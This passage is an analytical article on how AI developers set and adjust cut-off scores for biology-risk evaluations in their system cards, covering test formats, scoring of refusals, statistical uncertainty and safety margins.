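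The cut-off for high concern also became stricter, though its label stayed the same. In the system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, a model was of high concern if it evaded every screening method for at least one virus. In the September card, it has to meet all five criteria for all ten viruses on every method. A model that evaded every method for nine viruses and failed on the tenth would have been of high concern under the earlier standard, but would now miss even the low-concern standard, which requires success on all ten viruses with at least one method. No model in these cards meets the low-concern standard.

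All-or-nothing standards arguably make sense when the real task has many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) sets a cut-off of 50% on a protein-binding test because errors compound, so one unreliable step can make a whole project fail. The arithmetic is correct, since ten steps all succeed about 0.1% of the time if each works half the time, and 35% of the time if each works 90% of the time. But the test asks a model to find the one protein among five that binds to a target. Getting half of those questions right isn't the same as making a laboratory step work half the time, so the 50% cut-off still depends on the format of the test. OpenAI has since decided to retire it.

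### ProtocolQA with and without options

OpenAI measured the experts again when it changed the format of another biology test, ProtocolQA, by the research organization FutureHouse. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, along with its disappointing result, and the task is to correct the procedure. OpenAI removed the options from 108 of the multiple-choice questions, so that the model had to write a short answer. OpenAI considers this version harder and more realistic.

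OpenAI then had 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answer the written version. In the April 2025 card, it reported a median human score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. The o3 and o4-mini models all scored below the consensus. Only a version of o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse beat the median.

This was the right way to change a format, because comparing the models with a human score from the multiple-choice version would have made them look weaker than they were.

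The new cut-off is still an estimate. The September 2026 card describes the same 54% as the experts' 80th percentile, a score that only about four of the 19 would reach. If their scores were normally distributed around 42%, the standard error of that percentile would be close to 5 points, so another panel could easily have produced a cut-off of 50% or 58%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on this test, or 45.4% if its refusals count as right answers. The higher score is 8.6 points below the 54% cut-off, and its standard error on 108 questions is 4.8 points. If sampling is the only source of error, the chance that Astra's true score is above the cut-off is about 4%. If using another reasonable way to grade the written answers would also shift scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance is about 11%.

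Refusals make a bigger difference elsewhere. OpenAI's models decline some questions about dangerous biology, so OpenAI reports each score twice. These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold:

| Test | Answer format | Cut-off (%) | Refusals count as wrong (%) | Refusals count as right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select every true statement | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | Written | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
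| Tacit knowledge | One of four options | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts refusals as right and concludes that Astra is above the cut-off on three of the four tests. If it counted them as wrong, Astra would be above the cut-off on two. Its score on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers practical know-how that people rarely write down, would drop by 27 points, putting it below the cut-off.

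Astra got 38 of that test's 60 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. To reach 80%, it would have needed 10 of those 16. Guessing would have got it about 4. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 and scored 86%, but the refused questions may well be the hardest. The higher figure probably still leads to the correct finding, although 90% exaggerates what the model knows.

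OpenAI also set the cut-off for this test differently from the others. It took the most common expert answer to each question and used the share of those answers that were right, 80%, as the cut-off. Its April 2025 card gave the 80th percentile of individual experts as 63%. Had OpenAI used that percentile as the cut-off, as it does for the other three tests, Astra would have passed by a third of a point with every refusal counted as wrong.

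Anthropic and OpenAI set very different cut-offs on a test of designing viral shells for gene therapy. Both use versions from Dyno Therapeutics and compare their models with ESM-2, an openly available model trained on protein sequences. Anthropic treats a model as notable if it beats ESM-2 by reasoning alone. OpenAI gives its models 5,000 labelled examples and sets the cut-off at a correlation of 0.600. On OpenAI's version, ESM-2 gets 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, so Astra is below OpenAI's cut-off but would be far above one set at ESM-2's level. The two companies' tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a stricter cut-off makes sense for OpenAI because it uses the result as a sign of the higher, Critical threshold. Still, a report that a model "passed" or "failed" the Dyno test would mean little without stating which cut-off was used.

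### What a safety team can do about it

When a team replaces an old test or program and wants to keep its cut-off, the natural remedy is linking, which requires running the same models on both versions. OpenAI did this with its hacking challenges in 2025. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set because it was much harder, so OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on it as well as the new ChatGPT agent. The agent performed about as well as they did. Without the reruns, it might have looked much worse. On the old set, o3 had solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. If the drop is relative rather than in percentage points, an equally able model would have solved only about 30–41% of the new ones.

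Two models are enough to show that a test has become harder, but not to move a cut-off precisely. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, the average shift has a standard error of 3.5 points with two models and 1.1 points with 20. Some of the models should also score near the cut-off. Anthropic's two reruns of VCT scored 0.55 and 0.59, so they are weak evidence of how the new software would change the score of a model at 0.22. The conversion is also safer in logits than in percentage points.

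For a new test, it is better to give people and models the same format from the start. This removes the need to convert between two human baselines and produces a cut-off that outsiders can understand. It is expensive, which is why the panels are small: 36 virologists for VCT, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. The comparison could still depend on the format, because removing the answer options might lower a model's score by more or less than a biologist's. That is a defect if the format is only a convenience, but not if a misuser would need written answers from the model.

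When nobody knows which scoring rule is right, reporting a range takes little work and doesn't hide the uncertainty. OpenAI's pair of scores for refusals is one example. The choice of rule matters only if the cut-off falls between the two ends of the range, as it does on the tacit-knowledge test. The team then needs a further rule for which end to use, and OpenAI's choice of the upper end fits the aim of not missing a danger.

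The upper end of the range becomes less useful as models refuse more, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes Astra's large jumps on some of these tests mostly to safety training that led to more refusals, so a chart of the adjusted scores over time would suggest that capability was rising when it might not be. Testing a version of the model without that training narrows the range because that version refuses less. Anthropic takes several of its virology scores from such a version, and OpenAI uses one for its Critical tests.

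A safety margin accounts for the remaining uncertainty. To have at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly at the cut-off, a team would need to lower the cut-off by 1.645 standard deviations. On Anthropic's first long-form task, a standard deviation of 0.03 would put the lowered cut-off at 0.75. All five models in the earlier table would then be above it, including Mythos 5 with its short answers, and differences in style would no longer change the finding from one release to the next.

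Linking should first correct for the average shift between formats, leaving the margin to cover only differences in the format effect between models. A team that used a margin alone to absorb a drop of 20 or 30 points would flag almost every model tested in the format without the drop. Even after linking, the remaining differences can lower the cut-off substantially. In the invented test with a guessing floor, linking gave a cloze cut-off of 42%. If the format effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a 5% margin lowers that cut-off to 34%, only nine points above what a model gets by guessing.
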